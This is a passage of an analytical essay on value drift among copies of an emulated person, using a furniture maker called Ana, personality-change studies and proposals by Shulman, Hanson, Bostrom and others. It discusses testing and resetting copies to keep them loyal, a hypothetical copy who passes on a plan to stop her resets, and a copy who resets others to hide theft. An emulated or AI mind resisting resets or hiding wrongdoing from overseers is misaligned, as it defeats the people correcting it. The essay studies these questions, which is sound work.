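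People might exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American study that had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They measured agreement between two sets of answers on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.52 for the adults who took the test twice, 0.51 for people's memories of their past selves and 0.65 for their forecasts. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

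Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wasn't convinced, because the psychologists hadn't followed their own participants over time and the American study used a different questionnaire. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Ana is sure that in ten years she will be either much more sociable or much less so, and thinks both equally likely. Her best single forecast is her present score, which would count as expecting no change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they would "change as a person", and again people expected less change than they remembered. Jarrett thought this only partly answered the objection.

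Expecting no change can also be accurate, at least on average. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 expected their openness to experience to stay the same over the next ten years. That fits a review of earlier studies, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. The illusion may not be universal. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

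In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed the same people over time, as Jarrett had asked. They tested the personality and values of 155 American students twice, a year apart, and of 203 final-year students before and after graduation, four months apart. Both groups changed more than they had predicted and more than they later remembered.

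The students were especially bad at predicting changes for the worse. In the first group, about half scored lower after a year on traits that most people would like more of, such as conscientiousness. Their scores fell by an average of 12 points out of 100, although they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. The other half's scores rose by 13 points, when they had predicted about 8. An original who imagines her copies in ten years may therefore picture five slightly better versions of herself.

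Some of the measured change was probably noise, since people give slightly different answers even when they haven't changed. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires, and the more reliable one was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern. Their study measured changes in values directly, but over a year at most, so it can't show how much somebody's concern for honest dealing would change over forty years.

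Researchers have also argued about whether people misjudge their future life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used ratings that 2,390 American adults gave three times, about nine years apart. Only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent had expected too much. The average rating hardly moved. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that an average can stay level while individuals' ratings rise and fall. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, answered that the direction of each person's change also matters. Ratings had moved by 0.97 points on average, up or down, compared with a predicted 0.82, but people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too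 much improvement.

The average person's personality changes over a lifetime. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running studies of 166,971 people in four countries. Average changes in personality between adolescence and old age were about as large as changes in income, health and self-esteem, and often larger. Yet 887 Americans surveyed for the paper rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else they were asked about. If such trends come with age or experience, five copies of the same age would tend to follow them together.

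### At a hundred times normal speed

Suppose the council speeds up only copy three, by a factor of a hundred, so that she can plan the firm's future. She would gain a century of experience in one calendar year. The data that Wright and colleagues used run from 1984 to 2024, and copy three would live through that many years in less than five months. Some people in those studies were over a hundred, but if Ana was fifty when she was scanned, copy three would be 150 by the end of the year, and nobody has ever lived that long.

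Speed would also isolate copy three. If a joiner took ten minutes to answer a question, she would wait nearly seventeen hours. Her only company would be other fast copies, who might all be copies of Ana, and otherwise she would have none. At ten thousand times normal speed, a day would last 27 years for her. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum essay that is mostly hopeful about emulations, offers running one this much faster than its surroundings as an example of how to drive it insane. A participant in *Ideas wanted* doubted that a very old emulation would count as intelligent unless some mechanism kept it sane, and said that people may or may not naturally have one.

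In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects a milder decline. He argues that minds become less flexible with subjective experience, even without an aging body, so older emulations would eventually lose their jobs to younger ones. He bases this partly on people, who tend to get worse at solving unfamiliar problems as they age but keep much of what they know. He also compares minds to large computer programs, which become harder to modify as changes pile up.

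Neither comparison shows how quickly this would happen to an emulation. Some of the decline in older people comes from ageing brain tissue, which an emulation might avoid. A brain also may not accumulate changes the way a program does. In the surveys by Quoidbach and colleagues, older people reported less change in their personalities and values, but no respondent was older than 68.

If Hanson is right, a very old copy's values might change slowly, but that wouldn't make her a reliable guide to what Ana would have wanted. Copy three could change a great deal in her first fifty years and then become too rigid to change back. She might also be slow to notice that customers no longer wanted the kind of furniture she had spent a century planning to sell.

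### Drift that the copies share

The Anas would find some kinds of value drift easier to notice than others. Suppose a score out of 100 measures how strongly someone prioritises the firm's reputation over this year's profit. All five copies start with Ana's score. Each year, every copy's score moves by a step that all five share plus a step of her own. Each step is equally likely to be up or down and is independent of the others. The shared step has variance *c*, and each copy's own step has variance *s*.

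1. After *t* years, a copy has taken *t* shared steps and *t* of her own. The variances of independent steps add up, so her squared distance from Ana's score averages *t*(*c* + *s*).
2. Averaging the scores of *n* copies leaves the shared steps as they were, but the copies' own steps partly cancel. The squared distance of the council's average from Ana's score is therefore *t*(*c* + *s*/*n*), on average.
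3. The shared steps disappear when one copy's score is subtracted from another's. Two sets of individual steps remain, so the squared distance between two copies averages 2*ts*.

The table gives typical distances (the square roots of the average squared distances), in points, for five copies after ten years. Each copy drifts equally far from Ana in both cases.

| | Mostly individual drift (*c* = 1, *s* = 4) | Mostly shared drift (*c* = 4, *s* = 1) |
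|---|---|---|
| **One copy from Ana** | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| **The council's average from Ana** | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| **Two copies from each other** | 8.9 | 4.5 |

The copies in the last column agree with each other much more closely, but their council has moved further from Ana. They could work out *s* by comparing their judgements with each other's, but this would not reveal *c*. If *s* were zero, they would agree perfectly however far they had all drifted.

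Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could remove random drift by having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately and taking a majority vote. In the model, this reduces the drift from steps that each copy takes on her own. Adding more Anas wouldn't reduce the drift from shared steps, just as it can't average out a mistake that they all make. Even with unlimited copies, the council in the last column would typically be 6.3 points from Ana after ten years.

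Copies of one person would probably share some of the drift that looks individual in a group of strangers. On most measures, about as many of the students that Molouki and colleagues followed went up as down, which might suggest that most drift is individual. But if some of them became more anxious because of their temperament, copies of one such student would probably all have become more anxious.

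If the shared drift came with experience rather than calendar time, copies who ran at different speeds could notice some of it. After a calendar year, copy three would have taken a hundred steps of shared drift and copy two only one, so their scores would differ by 99 of those steps. Copy two might then be able to tell from copy three how she herself would change with more experience.

The model could easily overstate how far copies would drift from the original. In the figures that Harris and Busseri used, people's ratings of their satisfaction with life correlated at 0.46 between the first and second surveys and 0.52 between the second and third. If all the changes had accumulated like the steps in the model, the correlation over all eighteen years would have been about 0.24 (0.46 times 0.52), but it was 0.45. Much of the change over nine years must therefore have been temporary, or noise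 in the ratings. Satisfaction isn't a value, but if values behave similarly, copies would stay closer to the original than the model predicts.

They would drift further if something pushed them steadily in one direction. If working at a virtual desk lowered every copy's score by half a point a year, the council would be 5 points from Ana after ten years and 50 after a subjective century.

### Whether the copies' aims would stay compatible

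Some forum writers are confident that they and their copies would keep wanting the same things. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one writer says he doesn't think his emulation would plot against him, even if it ran much faster than he did. He expects it would feel attached to him, and he would be on its side. In his view, both would still want to prevent global disasters, protect his family and friends, and find the answer to a famous open problem in mathematics.

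His confidence has limits. He expects that, without deliberate precautions, an emulation made from a single scan would drift away from him and would have to keep studying him just to know what he wanted. He thinks near-perfect agreement would probably break down under most conditions, perhaps leaving an emulation that cared about him only somewhat. He also wants to take part in these projects himself, and he isn't sure how far his emulation's participation would satisfy that wish.

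The poll respondent who wanted at least eleven copies gave a different reason for expecting their main goals to stay compatible. He said he was mature enough. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people of all ages tend to think this about themselves. He may still be right, especially if his copies run at normal speed and talk to each other often. But his confidence is weak evidence, because he would probably have been about as confident ten years earlier.

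By contrast, a participant in *Ideas wanted* predicted "massive, swift value drift" unless something prevented it. He expected this even if emulated minds stayed within the current human range, though he thought they would go beyond it. Finnveden and colleagues also see drift as a drawback of using emulations to carry out an institution's aims, noting that people's values change in many unnecessary ways.

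These predictions are partly about different lengths of time. The participant in *Ideas wanted* was describing a world in which emulations might live through centuries and compete to make more copies. Five Anas working at ordinary speed each have only ten years of experience after ten calendar years, and Ana could have changed as much in her own life without anyone doubting that she still had her own judgement.

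The hopeful writers are also mostly thinking of large aims, and copies could share those for a long time while disagreeing about how to balance them. After ten years, all five Anas may still want the workshop to survive, the joints to be tight and the staff to get a fair deal. If another hotel then asks for four hundred chairs at a price that leaves too little time for careful work, copy one may accept because the hotel pays in advance, and copy four may refuse because the chairs would be ugly. Both still have all of Ana's aims, but at least one of them no longer weighs those aims as Ana did.

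## Ways to keep copies close to the original's judgement

Ten years after the scan, copy one would take the second hotel's order and copy four would refuse it, and neither can show that she judges as Ana did. The council could have avoided this dispute by regularly resetting every copy to Ana's saved state. A reset copy judges exactly as Ana did on the day of the scan, but she knows nothing learned at the firm since.

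### Testing one state and using it briefly

In his account of superorganisms, Shulman combines this kind of replacement with testing.

1. An operator starts many copies from one saved state, gives them psychological tests, puts them in staged situations and inspects the running software for signs of disloyalty.
2. If the copies pass, the operator starts as many more as there are jobs to do. Each begins with the motives that the tests examined.
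3. Each copy works for a short time. The operator then deletes it, before experience can change its values, and starts another from the same state.
4. The copies accept this because they care more about the group's aims than about their own survival.

The operator can learn more about a saved state than an employer can learn about a job applicant, because each fresh copy has no memory of earlier tests. Suppose a thousand fresh Anas each find that a customer has paid twice by mistake, and all of them return the money. The operator can then be about 95 per cent confident that a fresh Ana would keep the money less than 0.3 per cent of the time. That result covers only situations like the test, and is weak evidence about how Ana would handle a much larger sum or act after a month spent on unpaid invoices. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies can also reveal psychological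 weaknesses, which an attacker could then exploit in every member of the clan. A dishonest operator could use the same kind of tests to find out which lies Ana believes.

Shulman expects gains in output as well as loyalty. People work much better at some times than others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. An operator could save an emulation at its sharpest and start a copy from that state for each short job. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid emulations who insisted on staying alive. His account is therefore largely a forecast that superorganisms would dominate an unregulated market, whether or not anyone approves of them.

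He also thinks they would be more willing to fight. In his example, a country could destroy its enemy with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of its own population. Individuals who valued their own lives would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could build new hardware, start new copies and treat the loss as routine.

A government could use the same method to staff its army, police and civil service with copies of a few tested states, and replace each copy before it began to have doubts. Shulman imagines as many as one such copy for every other resident. The copies might enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, but he warns that they might instead enforce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictatorships have often ended because soldiers or officials changed sides, which these copies would never do. In *Whole Brain Emulation,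 as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said that an emulation who started to feel differently could "reboot from disk", and that Big Brother could use this to keep people's goals as he wanted them. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent anyone from building such a system.

Resets could help rivals trust each other too. Shulman suggests that countries could let joint teams of inspectors search anywhere for forbidden weapons if the inspectors were regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so that they carried no other secrets home. But resets can also erase evidence of wrongdoing. If copy five controlled Ana's operator, she could steal from the firm, then reset the other four to the day before they found out.

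### What Hanson's reply depends on

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination can bring large gains but doubts this is a good way to get them. He expects innovation to suffer because copies who keep returning to one state can't specialise, and copies who do specialise may be hard to merge. He also thinks training emulations to be more devoted would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams.

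Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that the rest of the mind consults. If values are instead tangled up with the rest of the mind, keeping them the same across many specialists could be expensive. Property, contracts and trade provide most of the benefit of shared values without requiring them. Farmers have always faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without any of them having to care about the others' success. Hanson proposes similar contracts for copies, under which a copy stops running when it can no longer earn enough to cover its costs.

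Shulman's argument depends on most useful work coming in short stretches and on copies accepting deletion at the end of each one. His assumption that values stay the same for that long is much safer, since few people's values change in an afternoon. Hanson's argument depends on jobs in which experience counts for a lot and on courts that can enforce a contract against a copy who would rather go on living. It is therefore weakest where there is no court to appeal to, as between hostile countries. Piracy is also a problem for it, since labour makes up so much of a firm's costs that, as Shulman points out, trained emulations would be extremely tempting to copy illegally. A superorganism could limit its own numbers, and so keep its wages up, without a court, but it would still have to stop outsiders from stealing its saved states.

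For Ana's firm, Hanson has the better argument, because the copies do different jobs and can sign contracts that a court will enforce. But Hanson also expects all the workers in some trades to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and to coordinate a little better because their values match. The Anas could combine the two methods by resetting a copy who answers routine calls and letting the copy who deals with hotels keep learning.

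### How much time briefing takes

Even the copy who answers calls has to know what the firm sells. If a fresh copy needs *b* days of briefing and serves *T* days, including the briefing, the firm loses *b*/*T* of her time. Briefing also takes longer as the firm's history grows. If it takes three days at first and one more day each year, it will take thirteen days after ten years.

| Length of term | Time lost to 3 days' briefing | Time lost to 13 days' briefing |
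|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | 43% | she never starts work |
| **30 days** | 10% | 43% |
| **365 days** | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Longer terms waste less time on briefing but allow more value drift. If the loss from drift is proportional to the length of the term, *T*, the firm loses a share *kT* of each copy's usefulness to drift and *b*/*T* to briefing. The total loss is smallest when *T* is the square root of *b*/*k*. Suppose drift reduces a copy's usefulness by 1 per cent over a hundred-day term, so that *k* is 0.0001. The best term is then about 173 days when briefing takes three days, and about 361 days when it takes thirteen. Nobody knows *k* for an emulation, but if the loss is proportional, a fourfold increase in briefing doubles the best term whatever *k* is. An old firm should therefore replace its copies less often than a new one.

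Shulman suggests a way to reduce the time lost to briefing. The operator can brief one copy, save her state, and start all the others from there. If five Anas each serve a seven-day term that includes the same three days of briefing, the firm runs those three days only once and gets twenty days of work. Briefing then takes up 13 per cent of the total running time instead of 43 per cent.

The firm could also update the briefed state daily. Each morning, one Ana would spend an hour reading the previous day's notes. The operator would then save her state, start five copies from it for the day's work, and delete all five in the evening. The saved Ana would resume reading the next morning. Over ten years of 250 working days each, the firm would delete 12,500 copies, and the saved Ana would read for 2,500 hours, or about a year and a quarter of full-time work. If reading changed her no faster than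 other work, the earlier drift model would put her 2.5 points from the original, compared with 7.1 for a copy who had worked throughout.

She would also have learned only what somebody wrote down. A copy who has dealt with the hotel's buyer for years may know from a pause on the phone that he can't pay, but never think to write this down. The notes could also carry over attitudes that resets are supposed to remove. In one forum discussion, someone proposed resetting an emulated scientist every hour and letting him pass only a virtual library to his next version. A critic asked what would happen if he came to dislike the resets and used the library to pass on a plan to stop them. Another pointed out that reading the library would eventually take up the whole hour.

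A short term may itself affect a copy's judgement. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) describes awareness of death as a central force behind human activity. A copy of Ana who will be gone by Friday may be less careful about a contract because, unlike Ana, she doesn't expect to be around if it goes wrong. She may also be too upset to think about the contract at all. Even if she has all of Ana's values on Monday, she could be a poor guide to what Ana would have decided.

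### Asking a restored original

The council could keep the five experienced Anas and occasionally start a fresh copy from the scan to ask for her opinion. Finnveden and colleagues compare storing a mind with storing a text. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a modern technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. But an institution that had stored its founder's mind could describe a new problem to her and ask follow-up questions.

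A fresh copy restored from the original scan can reveal drift that the five copies share, which they can't detect by comparing themselves with each other. The council could write a hundred invented cases about customers who pay late that require no knowledge of events since the scan. It could give the cases to all five Anas and to several fresh copies, changing the order of the questions for each fresh copy to show how much the answers vary by chance. If the fresh copies would give credit in about 80 cases and the council's members in about 50, the members have probably changed together. They could then explain their reasons to a fresh copy and ask whether she thinks they have become wiser or just harsher.

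Asking her about the second hotel's order would be harder, because she would first need to learn a lot about the last ten years, and whoever briefed her could influence her answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that even a good decision can sound terrible in summary, so an institution would need either strict rules for fair summaries or strong evidence before concluding that somebody had drifted. They suggest briefing several restored copies in different ways, letting them discuss the problem, and asking some of them how to brief the others. At Ana's firm, copies one and four could each brief a fresh Ana, and the two fresh Anas could then compare their briefings. If each still sided with the copy who had briefed her, the council would have learned that Ana's values don't clearly settle the question.

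Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. A fresh Ana might not know whether a contract was the best available, but she could notice that it required the firm to cheat its customers, so the council might ask her to approve any unusually large contract. It shouldn't ask her how long four hundred chairs will take, because she will underestimate the time just as Ana did. The five have had ten years to learn better, and a reset would erase what they learned.

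Every consultation also adds another claimant to the workshop, who may well want to stay and run it.

### Archives, merging and a living original

The copies could consult an archive of Ana's letters and decisions without waking anyone. If she once wrote that she had given a struggling café three extra months to pay because its owner had been honest with her, they might use that letter to settle an argument about a similar customer. But the archive wouldn't cover many new questions.

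The operator could also save each copy's state every year. If copy one gave credit readily at the scan but rarely does ten years later, the council could find out when she changed. It could restore her state from year five, ask it the same questions, and then try an earlier or later year depending on the answers. If she changed once and didn't change back, four restorations would identify the year. The others could then look into what happened to her that year. She might have become less willing to give credit because she discovered a fraud that they had forgotten, or just because she had a miserable winter.

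The operator might try to rejoin copies that have grown apart. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, are more hopeful about this than Hanson. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and they become two separate minds if a surgeon cuts those fibres. Sotala and Valpola therefore suggest that enough new connections between two brains could turn two minds into one. Making those connections between living brains would be very difficult, but making them between two emulations on the same computer might be little different from adding a connection within one of them.

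The joined brains would still have to learn to interpret each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to take months or even years to integrate with an artificial extension of itself. Copies of Ana might integrate faster because they started with the same wiring, but nobody knows. Sotala and Valpola also warn that a merged mind might have preferences that neither of the earlier minds had. People may discover too late that they agreed only in general terms. In one example, two communists merge and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

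Even a successful merger wouldn't restore the original Ana's judgement. Combining copy one's caution about money with copy four's pride in the work might produce a better-balanced furniture maker, but any change that both had undergone would remain. The firm would also have to decide whether the merged Ana had one vote or two, and whether she was bound by a contract that only one of the copies had signed. Sotala and Valpola suggest that copies might be able to share memories without sharing desires. Copy four could then remember years of unpaid invoices without becoming as suspicious as copy one. This would be hard if a person's values aren't stored separately from her memories.

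If the scan had left Ana alive, the copies could have kept studying her to find out what she wanted. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes an artificial version of this, in which a program keeps learning about someone's brain and behaviour, acts on its best guess about her interests, and regards itself as an unfinished copy of her. But a living Ana would change too, and after ten years her copies might have to choose between what she wanted when they branched and what she wanted now. A copy running at a hundred times normal speed would also experience almost two years between weekly conversations with Ana.

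### Whether the original's judgement is the right standard

All these methods compare the copies with Ana on a particular day, and she may not have been entirely happy with herself then. Suppose she was short-tempered with apprentices and wished she weren't, and six years later copy two has become patient. A restored Ana would notice the difference and be delighted. The council should therefore care more about whether Ana would approve of a change than about how far a copy has moved from her.

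Her approval is harder to interpret when she would welcome a change only after living through what caused it. Suppose copy four spends several years hearing what late nights are doing to one joiner's family, and comes to believe that the firm should turn down some profitable orders so that its staff can spend their evenings at home. A fresh Ana who hears about this for ten minutes may think copy four has gone soft, even if the change is real growth. If she spends the same years listening to the same joiner, she may agree with copy four, but by then she will have changed too, and may have drifted in the same way.

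Finnveden and colleagues count it as a sign of drift when a mind's conclusion depends on something it would itself consider irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. To check for this, the council could let twenty fresh Anas hear the case for free evenings in different orders, from different employees. If nearly all of them came to agree with copy four, her view would probably not depend on her happening to know that one joiner. The test isn't conclusive, because an argument that exploited a weakness in Ana's thinking could persuade all twenty.

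An institution that feared drift above all else could avoid it by refusing to consider new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues say it might give up philosophy, or even stop all technological and social change, though they hope few institutions would want to. The Anas could similarly ban discussion of what the firm is for, but they might then keep Ana's values only because they had never heard the argument that would have changed her mind.

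Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more limited role for earlier saved states, which could observe the effects of a change to a mind and then approve or veto it. They also advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly changes that might remove the desire to reverse them. The council could follow this advice by letting a fresh Ana delay anything that can't be undone, such as selling the building or destroying the old saved states. She wouldn't need a say in whether copy two becomes more patient.

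How much authority a restored Ana should have depends on why the council exists. If Ana had left money in trust and asked her copies to spend it as she would have wanted, they would have a strong reason to keep consulting her stored judgement. But the five Anas own the workshop themselves. If they all decide after ten years that they would rather build boats, a restored Ana can object, but it is hard to see why they should need her permission.

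### Whether ending a copy is a death

Which of these methods the Anas could decently use depends largely on whether a reset is a kind of killing. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. *Can software suffer?*, Cision's announcement of Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), includes the question of when it would be appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always brings an irreversible end to someone's experience and identity. But an emulation could have a "partial death", in which it is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup.

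On this view, a copy who ends painlessly after one day has lost a day. By contrast, Shulman and Bostrom note that she has an adult's mind and could have lived for a very long time, but has existed for only one day. If dying young when others live long is a great loss, or very unfair, she may have an especially strong claim to the resources she needs to keep living. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

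Short terms look harmless only on the first view, and even on that view they don't reduce the total memory lost. If one post in the firm always has a copy in it, a seven-day term means about 52 deletions a year, each destroying seven days of memories, while a thirty-day term means about 12, each destroying thirty. Either way, the firm loses about a year of memories every year. If each deletion is a death, the shorter term also causes more than four times as many deaths. The firm would need some other reason to prefer it, such as a belief that losing thirty days at once is much worse than losing seven days several times.

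The Anas might reply that every copy remembers agreeing to this before she branched. But like the one-day copy in Karnofsky's story, she agreed when she could still expect to carry on afterwards, and now she can't unless she thinks of another Ana as her own future. A patient who has agreed to an operation can usually still refuse on the day, and it would be strange if an earlier agreement were more binding when the copy's life was at stake. Her agreement may justify the firm in not paying to run her at full speed indefinitely, but it seems a poor justification for deleting her while she objects.

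Repeating the arrangement doesn't make the consent better informed. In the scheme with the morning notes, the Ana who agrees each day is the one who reads for an hour, and she never remembers an evening. Every evening, five copies face deletion, and to each it feels like the first time. In the forum discussion about the scientist, one participant said he would volunteer for hourly resets if he were the best candidate, but would want shorter test runs first to get used to the idea. The test runs couldn't do that, because each reset would erase his memory of the test.

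Bostrom and Shulman think informed consent isn't always enough to protect a digital mind, particularly if somebody has engineered the consent, or if one unusually compliant person can copy herself into a large exploited class. Shulman's superorganism could have both problems, because it starts with people who accept deletion and then trains their copies to accept it more firmly. Bostrom and Shulman also want creators to make minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and to avoid making miserable ones even if they would approve.

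The Anas could ask each temporary copy whether she accepts deletion on her last afternoon as well as on her first morning. An outsider should ask, and the copy should be able to choose a slow retirement or storage instead. If four in ten refused deletion, the council would know that the agreement copies gave on their first morning meant very little, and it should stop making copies on those terms.

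Storing a copy would avoid the irreversible stop that Sandberg describes, at least while somebody might still restart her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of some early AI systems so that society can benefit them later, when it is safer. Ana's firm could make a similar promise to a copy it could no longer afford to run. The copy would have to trust that whoever owned the firm in thirty years would still be willing to pay for the hardware.
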